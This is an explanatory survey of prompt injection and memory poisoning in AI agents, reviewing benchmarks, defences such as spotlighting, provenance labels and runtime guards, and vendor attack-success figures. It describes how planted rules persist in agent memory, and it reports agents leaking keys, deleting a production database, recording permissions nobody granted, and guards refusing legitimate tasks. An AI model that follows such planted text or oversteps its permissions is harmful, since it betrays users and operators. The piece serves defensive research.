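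Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, give the example of an email that requests a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. Whether the agent should pay depends on whether the approval is real. They also tested two detectors on 8,400 emails, half of which contained a claim of authority, such as a statement that the company had already authorised the assistant to reply. On a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation, the detectors scored 0.43 and 0.59.

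That result is unsurprising because the detectors saw only the email, not the user's actual permissions. An agent could ignore all such claims, but then it would also refuse refunds that the department head really had approved.

OpenAI similarly argues that when injected emails resemble ordinary business messages, screening them is as hard as detecting a lie or misinformation, and the screening software often lacks the context needed. The company compares an agent to a human customer-service worker. Some customers will deceive even a careful worker, so employers limit the refunds a worker can give.

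Defences designed specifically for false content can cause new failures. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, found that some defences for RAG systems prevented certain attacks but also introduced the attacker's answer in cases where it had not appeared before. An overall attack success rate can hide this, because the failures a defence prevents offset the ones it causes.

### An attack on the agent, or misinformation?

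The altered parcel record would fool a human clerk as well as an agent, so the attack is on the company's records. Agent data injection, by contrast, is clearly an attack on the agent, because it exploits the way a model reads data. A person who opened the same email in an ordinary mail program would see the real sender.

False web pages are harder to classify. Bi and colleagues describe a televised investigation from March 2026 whose makers invented a fitness tracker and posted many fake reviews of it online. Several chatbots then recommended the tracker. The reviews might have persuaded human shoppers too, but some errors should be obvious to a person. Yang and colleagues replaced answers in search results with absurd ones, such as "11" for the name of the German chancellor, and the models repeated the error in 12.6% of cases.

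Zhu and colleagues provide better evidence that agents accept claims they could have rejected. They had five models check each document and used only those that all five judged false. Three of these models then powered the research agents, and a single document put its false conclusion into 54.7% of reports on average. Because the documents were selected this way, the test doesn't measure how often models recognise false documents in general. But these models had recognised these documents as false when asked to check them, and often failed to do so while researching. Telling the agent to verify its evidence, having a second agent check the report, or doing both reduced adoption of the false conclusions from 60–76% to 15–62%, depending on the model and the defence.

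The text may not reveal whether anyone intended to deceive. Zhu and colleagues treat false documents as an ordinary hazard of the web, without assuming an attacker. A document can also mislead an agent without containing anything false. In *Lazy Grounding*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) planted accurate documents that answered a slightly different question from the user's, and search agents' accuracy fell by 5.9 points on average.

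False claims that are hard to check are likely to fool both people and agents. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026), a survey, describes tests in which researchers added one unreliable website to real search results. Misinformation that was hard to verify was the most dangerous. A more careful agent might catch a chancellor called "11", but it would have to ask the carrier to catch the altered parcel record, as a human clerk would.

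## Can the influence survive into a later session?

A session is one run or conversation with its own context. When it ends, the software normally discards that context, including any injected text. But many agents have persistent memory, notes or files that they keep and reread in later sessions. Memory saves users from repeating their preferences and project details, but it also lets injected text influence an agent weeks after the email or web page that carried it is gone.

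### How agents remember

Coding agents often keep their memory in plain-text files. Claude Code loads CLAUDE.md at the start of every session, and Codex does the same with AGENTS.md. These configuration files contain standing rules, such as how to test code, and can point to other files with notes on the project or the user's preferences. The agent reads those other files only if it decides to follow the pointer (Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues, *Bad Memory*, 2026). Users may write the first version of these files and then let the agent update them.

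Other agents keep short notes, such as a user's preference for aisle seats, in a database. Software searches the database for notes relevant to the current request and adds them to the context. In some systems the model chooses what to save, while in others separate software processes every session when it ends.

The type of store affects whether the model sees saved text again. In an experiment reported in *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), planted text always reached the model in a later session if the software loaded the store automatically, but only about half the time if the agent had to search for the text.

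### Exposure, retention and adoption

Suppose a ticket tells the support agent to send all future refunds for a certain customer to a new bank account. The agent must first read the ticket (exposure). The agent or its memory software must then save the instruction (retention). In a later session, the agent must act on the saved instruction by paying a refund into the new account (adoption). An agent can read the instruction without saving it, or save it and later ignore it.

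Like other untrusted content, the ticket may supply information, such as new bank details, but its author has no authority to set rules for the agent. *MemHarmBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applies this distinction to memory. The distinction can be hard to see there, because a note with a customer's bank details may look the same whether an employee or a stranger supplied them.

### MemHarmBench

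*MemHarmBench*, published in November 2026, is a set of 288 test cases that combine 24 attack templates with 12 work settings, such as email, calendars and finance. In 192 cases, the planted instruction is indirect, arriving in content the agent reads. In the other 96, it is part of the task and comes from a collaborator without the authority to set rules. The researchers tested Claude Code and OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, each with GPT-5 and with Gemini 2.5 Flash. They ran every case three times on each of the four configurations, for 3,456 runs in total.

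Each case has two sessions. In the first, the agent encounters the planted instruction, and the researchers check whether its memory contains the complete rule. If so, they remove the planted content and start a new session with an ordinary task that doesn't mention the attacker's choice. In the paper's main example, an imported note tells the agent to name a different recipient in future summaries of an expense report. The note is gone by the second session, but the agent still names the attacker's recipient in an otherwise normal summary.

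The table gives the results for indirect attacks, with 576 runs per configuration. The last column is the share of all runs in which the agent both retained the rule and later adopted it.

| Agent and model | Retained the rule | Adopted it, if retained | Retained and adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, GPT-5 | 83.3% | 75.00% | 62.5% |
| OpenClaw, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.0% | 76.39% | 57.3% |
| Claude Code, GPT-5 | 91.7% | 62.50% | 57.3% |
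| Claude Code, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83.3% | 59.38% | 49.5% |

Adoption also depended on the attacker's goal. The average adoption rate across the configurations ranged from 35.43% for attempts to disrupt an operation or waste resources to 85.18% for attempts to change a protected setting.

In 55.71% of the runs where the agent had retained the rule, again averaged across configurations, it adopted the attacker's choice, finished the user's task and showed no anomaly. Anomalies were behaviours such as looping, contradicting itself or repeating steps without progress, so following the attacker's rule in an orderly way didn't count. The check for a finished task ignored whether the targeted value was correct. A monitor that looked only for failed tasks or erratic behaviour would therefore have missed more than half of these runs, though someone who knew the right recipient could still notice the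 error.

The retention rates probably overstate what would happen in ordinary use, because the task in the first session explicitly asks the agent to adopt a workflow convention. In one published case, the user tells the agent to adopt the workflow rules in an imported file, which arguably gives the file some authority. If the agent still doesn't save the rule, the researchers prompt it once more. The results are therefore weak evidence of how often an agent would save a rule it came across while doing something else. Files other than memory could also carry over between sessions and may have contributed to the adoption rates.

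Smaller experiments by Wang and colleagues removed the extra prompt and carried over only the agent's memory. In one, the attacker wanted a low-scoring option ranked first. When that option suited the user's request, the two agents, both running GPT-5, retained the attacker's rule in 60% and 50% of cases and adopted it in 45% and 35% of all cases. When the option suited the request poorly, retention fell to 30% and 25%, and adoption to 20% and 15%.

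Unrelated work weakened the influence only slowly. When Claude Code with GPT-5 had initially retained the rule, adoption fell from 70% immediately afterwards to 60% after four ordinary sessions. With Gemini, it fell from 62.5% to 50%. Four sessions is a short time for an assistant used daily, so the rates could be much lower after several months.

### How planted text gets into memory

Gadgil and colleagues tried to use outside content to make Claude Code and Codex rewrite their memory files, and rarely succeeded. They don't give figures for these early attempts. Their result seems to conflict with the high retention rates for Claude Code in *MemHarmBench*, but in that benchmark the user had asked the agent to adopt a convention. The two studies also used different models, and Gadgil and colleagues ran Claude Code with Anthropic's own.

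An attacker may also be able to change the files without getting the model to do it. Gadgil and colleagues describe a Cisco demonstration in which a malicious software package altered Claude Code's memory across all of a user's projects. Anthropic has blocked that particular method. Users can also introduce hostile rules themselves by copying a configuration file from the internet.

When the model decides what to save, the share of planted content it saves varies widely from model to model. In *Ask, Forget, Repair*, Motwani (2026) asked six models what, if anything, they wanted to remember from each document in a simulated office. Claude Haiku 5.5 saved 6% of the planted items, while Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model, saved all of them. The other four saved between 25% and 53%. The five models other than Llama rejected most planted items that looked like blunt commands but saved about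 half of those that looked like ordinary updates.

Some of the cautious models also rejected information that the user needed. GPT-6 Luna saved none of the eight genuine payment accounts that arrived in outside documents.

Memory software may save planted text even if the model would not have saved it. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) tested five memory systems with GPT-5.6 Luna on 93 sequences of 3 to 35 tasks. They injected one text into each sequence, only in a tool result in the first task. Four systems stored at least part of the text in about 98–99% of sequences. The fifth, Mem0, which uses a model to extract facts from each session, stored at least part of the text in 60.75%.

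Stored text often had no further effect. Depending on the system, it returned to the context in 33–90% of later tasks, and the agent did what the attacker wanted in 8–21% of them. That happened at least once in 15–46% of the sequences. These rates reflect the risk in ordinary use better than those in *MemHarmBench*, because they include cases where the system didn't retain the text.

The planted text could also spread within memory. In 18–40% of the later tasks where it reappeared, at least part of it came from entries that the system had written or changed after the first task. Deleting the original entry would not have removed those copies.

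### What agents do with text already in memory

In their main experiment, Gadgil and colleagues put hostile rules directly into an agent's files and then gave it an ordinary task. They tested Claude Code with two Claude models and Codex with two GPT models. The table gives the share of ten attempts in which the agent did what the attacker wanted.

| Planted rule | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
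|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add code that exposes the user's private key | 80% | 0% | 30% | 0% |
| Install a package with known security flaws | 100% | 90% | 0% | 80% |
| Recommend a particular credit card | 10% | 0% | 40% | 100% |

Each rule was in a different file, so the rows don't show which goal is easiest for an attacker to achieve. GPT-5.2 scored zero for the package because it didn't carry out the installation rule, but it still treated the rule as legitimate. In one example, it copied the rule into AGENTS.md, the file that Codex always loads.

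An agent that refuses a planted rule may still leave it in memory. Gadgil and colleagues repeated the private-key test as a sequence of three sessions. Opus 4.7 never exposed the key, but the rule was still in its files at the end of all ten sequences. In the credit-card test, Opus identified the rule as a probable injection and asked the user whether to delete it. This was reasonable, since an agent that deletes instructions on suspicion may delete genuine ones. But until the user answers, a weaker model could still read the rule in a later session.

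Haiku 4.5 exposed the key in 60% of first coding sessions and in all of the second ones. By the second session, the project often contained code from the first that exposed the key, and the researchers think this made the rule look less suspicious.

Xie and colleagues tested whether an attacker's request planted in one session could influence an agent when an ordinary user gave it a task in the next. They used 486 cases and five models in an agent similar to OpenClaw, which could save the planted text in its memory, its files or the data kept by its tools. On average, the agent saved the text in 77.4% of cases. The text returned to the context in 86.3% of those cases, and when it returned, the agent did what the attacker wanted 64.6% of the time. Overall, 41.9% of attempts succeeded.

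Models with similar overall rates could fail at different points. In the shopping tests, GLM-5.1 saved the text in 37.0% of cases but acted on it every time it came back. Llama 3.1 8B saved it in 96.3% of cases but acted on it in 39.6% of the cases where it came back. A better filter on what enters memory would probably help GLM more than Llama.

False facts succeeded in 73.6% of attempts, compared with 35.5% for changes to the agent's actions and 6.8% for changes to its preferences. Agents often kept their existing criteria when a planted preference conflicted with them. This may not hold for every agent, since GPT-5.5 recommended the attacker's credit card in all ten of Gadgil and colleagues' trials.

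### Checking what goes into memory

A simple defence is to screen text before the agent saves it. Xie and colleagues tried four widely used detectors, which flagged between 0% and 14.8% of the attacks when they arrived, and between 0.4% and 36.2% when the planted text reappeared in the later session.

Better detectors would still have trouble with entries that look harmless when saved. *MemPoison* (2026) finds that checking entries one at a time misses those that cause harm only in combination with others or when a particular situation arises later. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) therefore recommends setting precise limits on what an agent may store and recording each entry's source. Gadgil and colleagues recommend that users review changes to the most influential files. Neither paper tests these proposals.

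Screening can also remove useful memories. Bhowmik (2026), in *The Price of Safety*, tested four defences on ordinary conversations with no attacks. None detectably changed the accuracy of the agent's answers, although the test could have missed a loss of a few percentage points. A filter that judged memories as the agent retrieved them withheld at least one memory for 14.9% of questions. Only two of a sample of 50 withheld memories contained anything that justified withholding them.

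Bhowmik also included a check on each memory's source, but the conversations had no source labels for it to use. The check never blocked anything, so its apparent lack of drawbacks isn't evidence that such a check would have none in practice.

### Recording where a memory came from

When an agent rewrites text in memory, it can lose the record of where the text came from, just as it can within a single run. A source label is useful only if it survives this rewriting. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) argues that software outside the model should record the original source and that no later rewriting should give a stored note more authority.

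Motwani tested this approach over 60 simulated sessions of office work, with 150 planted items per model. In one version, the software labeled notes from outside documents but let the model decide whether to act on them. In the other, the software enforced the labels. An untrusted note could not start an action on its own, and if the model tried to use one to make a payment or send data, the software showed the user the value and its source and asked for confirmation. The table gives the share of planted items that later caused a wrong action.

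| Model | No defence | Labels shown | Labels enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93% | 67% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28% | 15% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 1% | 0% |

Showing the labels was almost enough to protect four models, but Terra and especially Llama remained vulnerable. Llama's remaining 5% came from a simulated user approving one in ten harmful requests. When that user approved half of them, the figure rose to 15.3%.

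Enforcement also lowered the share of requests that the models completed correctly without involving the user when nobody was attacking, from 89–100% without a defence to 86% for all six models. The drop came from requests that depended on genuine outside facts, such as a supplier's new bank account, because the user had to supply or confirm each fact the first time the agent needed it. The software then treated the answer as the user's own statement, so the agent didn't have to ask again.

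Labels without enforcement were more disruptive for some models. Gemini completed only 70% of requests without help, and the two Claude models completed 75%. The software sometimes merged the user's answer with an older untrusted note and labelled the result untrusted, so the model asked the same question again. Keeping trusted and untrusted notes separate solved this.

Labels also made it easier to repair the memory. When Motwani withdrew all the malicious documents, 67–93% of the saved items remained in memories without labels, because the software couldn't identify which notes had come from those documents. With labels, none remained, but Motwani didn't measure how many genuine notes the repair also removed.

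The planted texts were simple and did not adapt to the defence, so a determined attacker might do better. The simulated user always gave the right answer when the agent asked for a missing detail, but a real user might look up the bank account in the same fraudulent email.

Stricter rules about sources can block much more legitimate work. Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol (2026), in *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering*, studied agents that had to remember who could approve purchases, system changes and trades. Even with no attacker, the agents sometimes recorded permissions that nobody had given. When the researchers deleted every permission unless all of its cited sources had authority to grant it, the share of unauthorised requests that the agent carried out fell from 23.5% to 7.3%, but the share of legitimate ones also fell, from 93.1% to 53.2%.

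The filter deleted valid permissions if the record also cited a colleague who had no authority to grant them. It missed some records that named the right approver but misstated the limits of the approval.

Rebuilding the memory from the full history after every third batch of messages worked better. Averaged over the three kinds of work, unauthorised actions fell from 27.7% to 4.3%, while legitimate ones rose slightly. The model that maintained the memory had to read up to three times as much text. If an attacker had planted text in the history, though, rebuilding would expose the model to it again unless someone had removed it first.

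## Why can't a prompt keep an agent on its path?

In Motwani's memory test, source labels protected Llama far better when software enforced them than when the model could only read them. A rule in a system prompt is like a label that the model can only read. A developer may write that the support agent must never send account data to anyone but the account holder, and the agent will usually comply. But if the agent proposes an email that breaks the rule, the software still sends it.

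The argument that no prompt can rule this out has four premises:

1. The developer's rules and the retrieved text reach the model as one sequence.
2. The markers that show where each piece of text came from are cues that the model has learned to heed. They don't block anything.
3. The model draws each step from probabilities that depend on the whole sequence.
4. The developer writes the prompt before the attacker chooses a text.

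If these are all true, a prompt can make bad paths rarer but can't exclude them.

### Why markers don't separate rules from data

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before each call, the software joins the system prompt, the employee's request, the ticket and the account record into one sequence, and the model predicts what comes next. Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024) trace prompt injection to this design in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*. The model receives a stream without boundaries, so it has no sure way to distinguish the developer's instructions from outside text.

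The software adds markers that show where the system prompt, the user's message and each tool result begin and end. Companies train their models to give these parts different degrees of authority, so that a tool result can supply information but not commands. But the markers are also tokens in the sequence, and they work only to the extent that the model has learned to respond to them. An operating system, by contrast, can block a program from reading a file regardless of the program's code.

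In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured how much models rely on markers. They trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to recognise which marker surrounded a passage. The training passages were identical except for their markers, so the probe had nothing else to learn from. They applied it to a conversation about gardening that included the model's own reasoning. The probe gave the reasoning passages an average probability of being reasoning of 85% with the correct markers, 83% without any markers, and 85% when the researchers marked the whole conversation as the user's. The model seems to have judged who was speaking by the style of the text and almost ignored the markers.

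This confusion also predicted failures. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out private data, the success rate rose from 2% where the probe measured the least confusion to 70% where it measured the most. That is only a correlation, but style is probably a cause. In a separate test, Ye and colleagues changed the style of hostile texts but kept their argument, and the success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

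A probe needs access to a model's internal activity, which outsiders don't have for most commercial models, so they can't rule out that newer ones respond to markers more reliably. Training can improve that reliability, but a better-trained model still treats the marker as evidence about the text, and other evidence can outweigh it.

### Why it matters that the attacker chooses second

Let r be the system prompt and z the text that an attacker plants. Write q(r, z) for the probability that the agent leaves its intended path on a run that contains both. A developer can try many versions of r and keep the one that makes q small for every known attack. The attacker then chooses z. Against an attacker with enough time and skill, the relevant quantity is the worst case:

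max over z of q(r, z)

Testing the prompt on a thousand known texts doesn't give an upper limit on how likely an attack is to divert the agent, because the attacker can write a new one. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) therefore argue that researchers should test defences with adaptive attacks, which the attacker revises in response to the defence. The developer can revise the prompt too, but only in response to texts they have already seen.

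An attacker can succeed with a text that usually fails by sending it many times. If each ticket has a 1% chance of getting the agent to disclose account data, an attacker who sends 100 can expect about one success.

Nothing in the design guarantees that a prompt will withstand every text, but this doesn't prove that every prompt has a text that defeats it. Experiments are needed to find out whether such texts exist.

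Kaptein and colleagues state the limitation of prompts more formally. They represent a rule as a function that software evaluates before a step takes place:

f(A, P, s\*, Σ) → [0, 1]

A is the agent, P is its path so far, s\* is the step it proposes, and Σ is a shared record of relevant facts about all the organisation's agents. The result is the probability that carrying out s\* would break the rule. Ordinary access control is a simple case in which the result depends only on the agent and the type of action, and is either 0 or 1.

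A prompt doesn't fit this definition. It changes the distribution over paths by making some proposals more likely and others less likely, but it never evaluates a proposal. Suppose a rule in the prompt reduces wrongful disclosures from 20 runs in 100 to 2. In those two runs, the email still goes out as it would have without the rule.

The same is true if the prompt tells the agent to consult a checker before it sends anything. Kaptein and colleagues call this voluntary compliance, because the agent may skip the check. The result stops depending on the agent's cooperation only if the software sends every proposal through the checker.

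### The comparison with SQL injection

Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, which developers know how to prevent with parameterised queries. In a parameterised query, the program gives the database a command with a gap in it, such as "find the customer whose name is ___", and supplies the visitor's input separately. The database treats the input as a name to look for, even if it looks like a command.

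A database engine handles commands and data differently, so a developer can keep them separate. In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that language models have no equivalent separation. A language model only predicts the next token. If a recruiter asks a model to assess a CV that contains hidden text asking for approval, both requests are part of the text it predicts from. Developers can train the model to favour the recruiter or mark which text is the CV, but in David C's view these measures only add a distinction that the underlying technology doesn't make.

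David C prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", a security term for a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into misusing its own. Developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but a language model is "inherently confusable", so they should limit what it can do when confused. If they can't accept the remaining risk, they may need to do the job without a language model.

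The two attacks also differ in how their targets use outside text. A database can store a customer's name without acting on it, but a support agent has to let the customer's ticket influence its steps. Even if the developer's text were perfectly separated from everyone else's, the agent would still have to decide which outside requests to follow.

David C's argument concerns current models, and somebody may design one that really separates commands from data. Hines and colleagues compare today's models to early telephone networks, which carried control tones on the same line as the callers' voices. People imitated the tones to make free calls until telephone companies moved the control signals to a separate channel. Hines and colleagues would like something similar for language models but saw no straightforward way to build it with the architectures of 2024. A separate channel for commands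 wouldn't help with the altered parcel record, which contains no command.

### Delimiters and spotlighting

Before looking for a new architecture, developers tried to make the existing boundaries more obvious. Hines and colleagues at Microsoft called three ways of doing this "spotlighting". The software can put special symbols, called delimiters, at the beginning and end of the untrusted text, insert a special character throughout it, or convert it into a code that the model can read. In each case, developers use the system prompt to explain the change and tell the model not to obey anything in the marked text.

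They tested these methods on 1,000 documents, each with a planted instruction to reply with a single keyword. When GPT-3.5-Turbo summarised the documents without a defence, more than half of the attacks succeeded. A plain warning in the system prompt made almost no difference. Delimiters cut the success rate by about half, inserted characters reduced it to 3.1%, and encoding reduced it to zero. These low rates are for simple attacks that did not adapt to the defence.

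Hines and colleagues themselves advised against delimiters, because an attacker who learned which symbols the developer used could use them too. They also said they did not clearly understand why spotlighting helped. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) suggests that, in tests on email summaries, the inserted marks worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of the planted text, which made the model less likely to react to it. So the method may have worked by garbling the attack rather than by showing the model which text to distrust. According to the paper, it will probably do poorly against attacks in some languages.

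Nasr and colleagues, including researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, then tested spotlighting with adaptive attacks. AgentDojo's fixed attacks had success rates as low as 1%, but the rate rose above 95% when an automated search could revise the attacks. People in a competition also found 265 successful attacks.

This result has two limits. Nasr and colleagues describe the version of spotlighting that uses delimiters, which spotlighting's inventors had advised against. They also gave the attacker plenty of computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defence could fail, not how much effort that would take. An ordinary attacker would probably do worse. Still, the texts that the premises allow for do exist, and fixed tests had missed them.

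Spotlighting doesn't look any better on more recent models. In *RAISED*, Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026) tested it on two open-weight models, Gemma 4 and Nemotron 3 Nano. They also tested prompt sandwiching, in which the software repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. The table gives the share of runs with injected text in which the agent did what the attacker wanted. AgentDyn is a benchmark in which outside content may also contain instructions that the agent needs to follow.

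| Addition to the prompt | Gemma, AgentDojo | Gemma, AgentDyn | Nemotron, AgentDojo | Nemotron, AgentDyn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.5% | 53.4% | 11.7% | 17.6% |
| Spotlighting | 43.9% | 54.6% | 11.4% | 17.5% |
| Repeating the request | 34.1% | 56.1% | 6.3% | 11.9% |

Spotlighting had essentially no effect here, even though the attacks were fixed in advance. Dhouib and colleagues were comparing these methods with their own training method, so they had less reason to optimize them. But the methods would have to work much better to bring Gemma's figures down to the 2024 figure of 3.1%.

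### Would repeating the rule be enough?

One possible explanation is that the agent loses track of its rules as tool results pile up. If so, repeating the rules after every result should help. Sandwiching is a similar defense, but it repeats the user's request instead of the developer's rules. It cut successful attacks on Nemotron by nearly half on AgentDojo and by about a third on AgentDyn. For Gemma, it helped a little on one benchmark and not at all on the other.

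Repetition can also interfere with ordinary work. When the software kept repeating the request without any attack present, Gemma's score on one test of tool use fell from 57.0 to 33.0, and Nemotron's fell from 30.0 to 19.0. Nemotron's score on a set of workplace tasks also fell, from 21.3 to 12.9. Some other scores fell by less or barely changed, so the effect depends heavily on the task and the model.

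Adaptive attacks also defeated sandwiching, which repeats the user's request. In tests by Nasr and colleagues, adaptive attacks raised the success rate from as low as 1% with fixed attacks to above 95%, and human participants found 178 attacks that worked. Repeating the request makes the user's task more prominent, but the agent can still be wrong about what that task requires.

Repeating a rule doesn't change any of the four premises. The repeated rule joins the same sequence as the attacker's text, and the attacker can plan for it. A reminder may still be worth having where attackers are unlikely to adapt, as it was for the research agent that Pan and colleagues tested.

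### Would removing the randomness be enough?

If random sampling is the problem, a developer could turn it off. Most language models have a temperature setting that controls this randomness. At zero, the model always picks the most likely next token, so in principle the same context always produces the same output.

Setting the temperature to zero does remove one kind of failure. If a planted text results in disclosure in only one of 100 runs, it may never do so at temperature zero. But if another text makes disclosure the model's most likely choice, that attack now works every time. In the notation above, q(r, z) becomes either 0 or 1 for each text, as long as the rest of the context stays the same. The attacker only needs to find one text for which q(r, z) is 1, and can then rely on that text.

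The main problem is therefore that the output depends on the attacker's text, and removing randomness does not reduce that dependence. Hines and colleagues found that temperature had no notable impact on how often injections succeeded, although they tested only models from 2023 and earlier.

### How much prompts do help

A prompt may prevent most violations even though it can't guarantee compliance. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 in episodes that posed a threat to an organisation's policy. The model broke the policy in 98.5% of these episodes when it hadn't seen the policy, and in 14.8% when the policy was in its prompt. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) reports a smaller drop in violations, from 286 of 300 risky cases to 122. The prompt in that study contained the organisation's general rules but not the facts needed to apply them, such as which customers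 a restriction covers.

These are large gains, and leaving the rules out of the prompt would be a mistake. But the starting figures are so high because the agents had no way of knowing the rules. A support agent that hasn't been told about a refund limit will often exceed it. Much of the improvement probably came from telling the agents the rules, so the gains don't show how well agents keep to a rule when somebody is trying to make them break it.

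*AIRGuard* (Qin, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of applying a policy that outside content may inform an agent but can't authorise its actions. One version only put the policy in the prompt, while the full system checked each proposed tool call and could stop it. The agent used GPT-5.4-mini and faced 100 malicious tasks and 50 ordinary ones, in areas such as finance, law and telecoms.

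| Version | Malicious tasks in which the attack succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 22% | 86% |
| Policy in the prompt only | 17% | 86% |
| Full runtime guard | 4% | 75% |

The policy in the prompt did not reduce the agent's utility, but it prevented few attacks. With only 100 malicious tasks, a difference of five points could be due to chance. The full guard prevented most attacks, but the agent completed fewer ordinary tasks, partly because it sometimes refused legitimate work or mistook it for an attack.

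The comparison doesn't measure indirect injection alone, because in half of the malicious tasks the harmful request came directly from the user. The full guard also does more than apply the same text outside the prompt. It tracks where information came from and estimates what an action would do, which no prompt wording could reproduce. The experiment therefore shows what a developer gains by adding the whole system, but it doesn't isolate the effect of moving the rules out of the prompt.

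*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) reports a much smaller test of an agent with access to classified files and email. Its only protection was a prompt telling it not to send out confidential data, and the injected attack succeeded in all five trials. Five trials are too few to establish a success rate, but they show that an injected attack can defeat such a prompt.

### Rules that only the model reads

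Developers still write many rules for the model to read. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 84 CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md files from 64 popular software projects. It classified 64% of the 2,116 statements in those files as rules, which required, prohibited or set conditions on the agent's actions. The rest described the project.

| What the rule concerns | Share of rules | Example |
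|---|---|---|
| Only the agent's reasoning or style | 17% | explain your reasoning before making changes |
| The contents of a file | 38% | prefer one way of declaring variables to another |
| A single action | 29% | never push code directly to the main branch |
| A sequence of actions or a flow of data | 16% | run all the tests before committing code |

So 83% of the rules concerned something that software could observe. AI agents did most of the classifying, although people reviewed a sample of 100 statements. The survey counts what developers write, not how often agents disobey it, and a project may enforce some of the same rules in other ways.

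Turning these rules into checks would take work, because only 26.4% of the observable ones were complete as written. For example, software that enforces a rule about running all the tests needs the command that runs them, which the rule usually doesn't include. A model can work out the command by reading the project, which helps explain why developers find it easier to leave the rule in the prompt.

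Baracaldo (2026), in *From Alignment to Access Control*, calls this habit "Pretty Please policy enforcement". A developer can put any rule into a prompt, and the system then appears to enforce it, although the developer has only asked the model to comply. Baracaldo, a researcher at IBM, classifies rules by how precise they are and enforcement methods by how reliable they are. A rule against flattering the user is vague, and no exact test for flattery exists, so only unreliable methods are available. A rule about who may delete a database is precise, and access control can enforce it reliably, so relying on a prompt to enforce a rule like this is a mistake.

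Baracaldo does not object to also describing the rules in the prompt, since this can help the model choose a suitable plan. The paper's main example is a coding agent that deleted a company's production database despite clear instructions not to change anything. The account mentions no attacker. If the agent's login had lacked permission to delete the database, the same decision would have produced an error message.

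## How often are current models still diverted?

Developers use both prompts and training to make their models resist injected instructions, and they test each new model before releasing it. In the best recent tests, more than 99% of single attacks fail. But an attack success rate means little unless you know what the agent was doing, how many times the attacker could try, and whether software outside the model helped stop the attack.

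### Training a model to resist

In 2024, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI proposed an "instruction hierarchy", which gives instructions in the system prompt the highest priority, followed by those in the user's message and then those in tool results. They trained a model on examples in which these sources conflicted. If a tool result contained an injected instruction, the correct response was the one the model would have given without it. The support ticket arrives as a tool result, so a model trained this way should answer the question about the bill and ignore the request for account data.

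Examples written in advance cover only attacks that somebody has already thought of, so developers have automated the search for new ones. Google DeepMind (2025) had an automated attacker generate injections designed to extract sensitive information, then trained its Gemini model to ignore them and carry out the user's original request. The company reports that this training made attacks succeed less often, with little effect on normal tasks. Anthropic says it rewarded Claude during training for refusing to follow injections planted in simulated web pages.

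The attacker in OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) is a language model trained through self-play, in which models improve by competing with each other. It earns a reward when its text diverts the model it is attacking. As that model learns to resist, the attacker has to find new texts, which become new training examples. OpenAI adopted this approach because people could not find weaknesses fast enough to keep up with its models.

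A model could learn to resist prompt injection by ignoring everything in its tool results, including customers' reasonable requests, so OpenAI also trains its models to keep completing legitimate tasks.

A model that has learned to resist one attacker may still be vulnerable to another. To account for this, OpenAI generated half of the fixed prompts in a recent model's jailbreak tests with an attacker it had not used in training. It doesn't describe a similar split for its prompt injection tests, which use GPT-Red, so tests by outsiders are especially useful there.

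### What the developers report

Most published figures come from system cards, the reports that developers issue with new models. The figures below cover models released up to September 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, but these newer models are not necessarily harder to divert.

OpenAI's own tests show a large improvement over the summer of 2026. In August, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, 3.77% of indirect attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published in September 2026, the figure for GPT-6 Astra was 0.21%. These are averages over single attempts, and OpenAI doesn't say whether safeguards outside the model were on.

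The improvement didn't extend to every new model. According to *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026), OpenAI reported in October that GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13% of indirect attacks. The other 2.87% succeeded, about 14 times the rate for Astra. Both models resisted 99.99% of direct attacks, but an agent that reads strangers' emails is more exposed to indirect attacks.

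The most widely used outside test comes from Gray Swan, a security company. Gray Swan built it with the British and American governments' AI testing institutes and several developers, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July. Participants in a competition looked for injections that would make agents do irreversible harm, such as leaking private data, destroying files or spending money. The version Anthropic used has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, chosen because they worked on several models.

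Without additional safeguards, a single attempt against Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time, and the chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 2.0%. The 15-attempt rate was 2.6% for Claude Mythos 5, a more capable Anthropic model, and 5.9% for Claude Sonnet 5. The lowest 15-attempt rate for another developer's model was 16.5%, for Muse Spark. Anthropic tested its competitors' models through their public services, which may have included safeguards.

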